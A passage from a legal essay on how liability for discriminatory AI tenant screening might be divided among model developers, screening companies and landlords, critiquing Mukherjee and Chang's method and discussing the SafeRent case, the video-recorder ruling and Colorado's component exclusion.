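Mukherjee and Chang offer a method for doing this in court. They draw the firms and the AI system as points on a graph, with a line for each firm's influence on the system. A court weighs each line using evidence of the system's objective, the harms its maker could foresee and the safeguards it included. In the SafeRent case, they give weight to the company's design of the score and draw a second line for the landlord's decision to use it.

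Their method puts the questions in a sensible order, but the SafeRent example shows its limits. They treat the settlement as strong evidence that a better design was feasible, although the court's order bars anyone from using it as evidence of liability. SafeRent agreed to stop scoring many voucher holders, which does not show that a less discriminatory score would have predicted equally well. They also consider the landlord careless for choosing a demonstrably flawed tool, but Metropolitan could not see the flaw. The weights are also qualitative, so a court dividing damages by relative fault would have to turn them into percentages.

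The strongest objection to dividing duties according to who made each choice is that harm may come from several choices combined. Suppose a model tends to treat a short rental history as a bad sign. The screening company's instructions ask it to consider "stability", and the landlord sets a cut-off that accepts the top half of applicants. Each choice is defensible, but together they exclude most recent immigrants, which could be discrimination by national origin. Each firm could truthfully say that its own choice would have been harmless without the others.

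The best reply is to make one firm responsible for testing the combination. The natural choice is the product builder, because it is the first to see the model, the instructions and real applicants together. In the third case the product builder is the model developer. In the first it is the landlord, who cannot run a meaningful test for disparate impact on 30 applicants, which is a good reason for her not to rank people with a chatbot.

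### Where the comparison with tenant scores fails

SafeRent designed its score to screen tenants, so people could judge the design by that purpose. Ignoring vouchers was a questionable choice in a product that landlords used for voucher holders. A general-purpose model has no single purpose that would make the same omission a fault. Its developer cannot test every use and may never have thought about vouchers.

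A model developer might therefore compare its product to a multipurpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang discuss a copyright version of this argument, based on a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that protected the maker of a video recorder because the machine had substantial lawful uses. Judge Lin's example of the spreadsheet maker in the Workday case would support the same comparison.

A language model that ranks applicants by "best tenant" makes a judgement that a spreadsheet does not. Colorado's act makes a similar distinction. It exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis, but only if they do not use machine learning or large language models.

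The seller of a spreadsheet or a video recorder usually cannot see how buyers use it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers processes every application that a landlord or screening company sends to it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor how customers use their services. Such a developer can detect a housing use more easily than a manufacturer could in 1984. This does not apply when the builder of a screening tool downloads the model and runs it itself.

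Under Colorado's component exclusion, a developer that searches its traffic for tenant scoring may gain the actual knowledge that disqualifies it, while a developer that never looks keeps the exclusion. The act could have used the standard it applies to model updates, which covers what a developer "knows or reasonably should know". That would remove the incentive not to look, but a developer with millions of customers would find it hard to predict which uses a court would expect it to have noticed.
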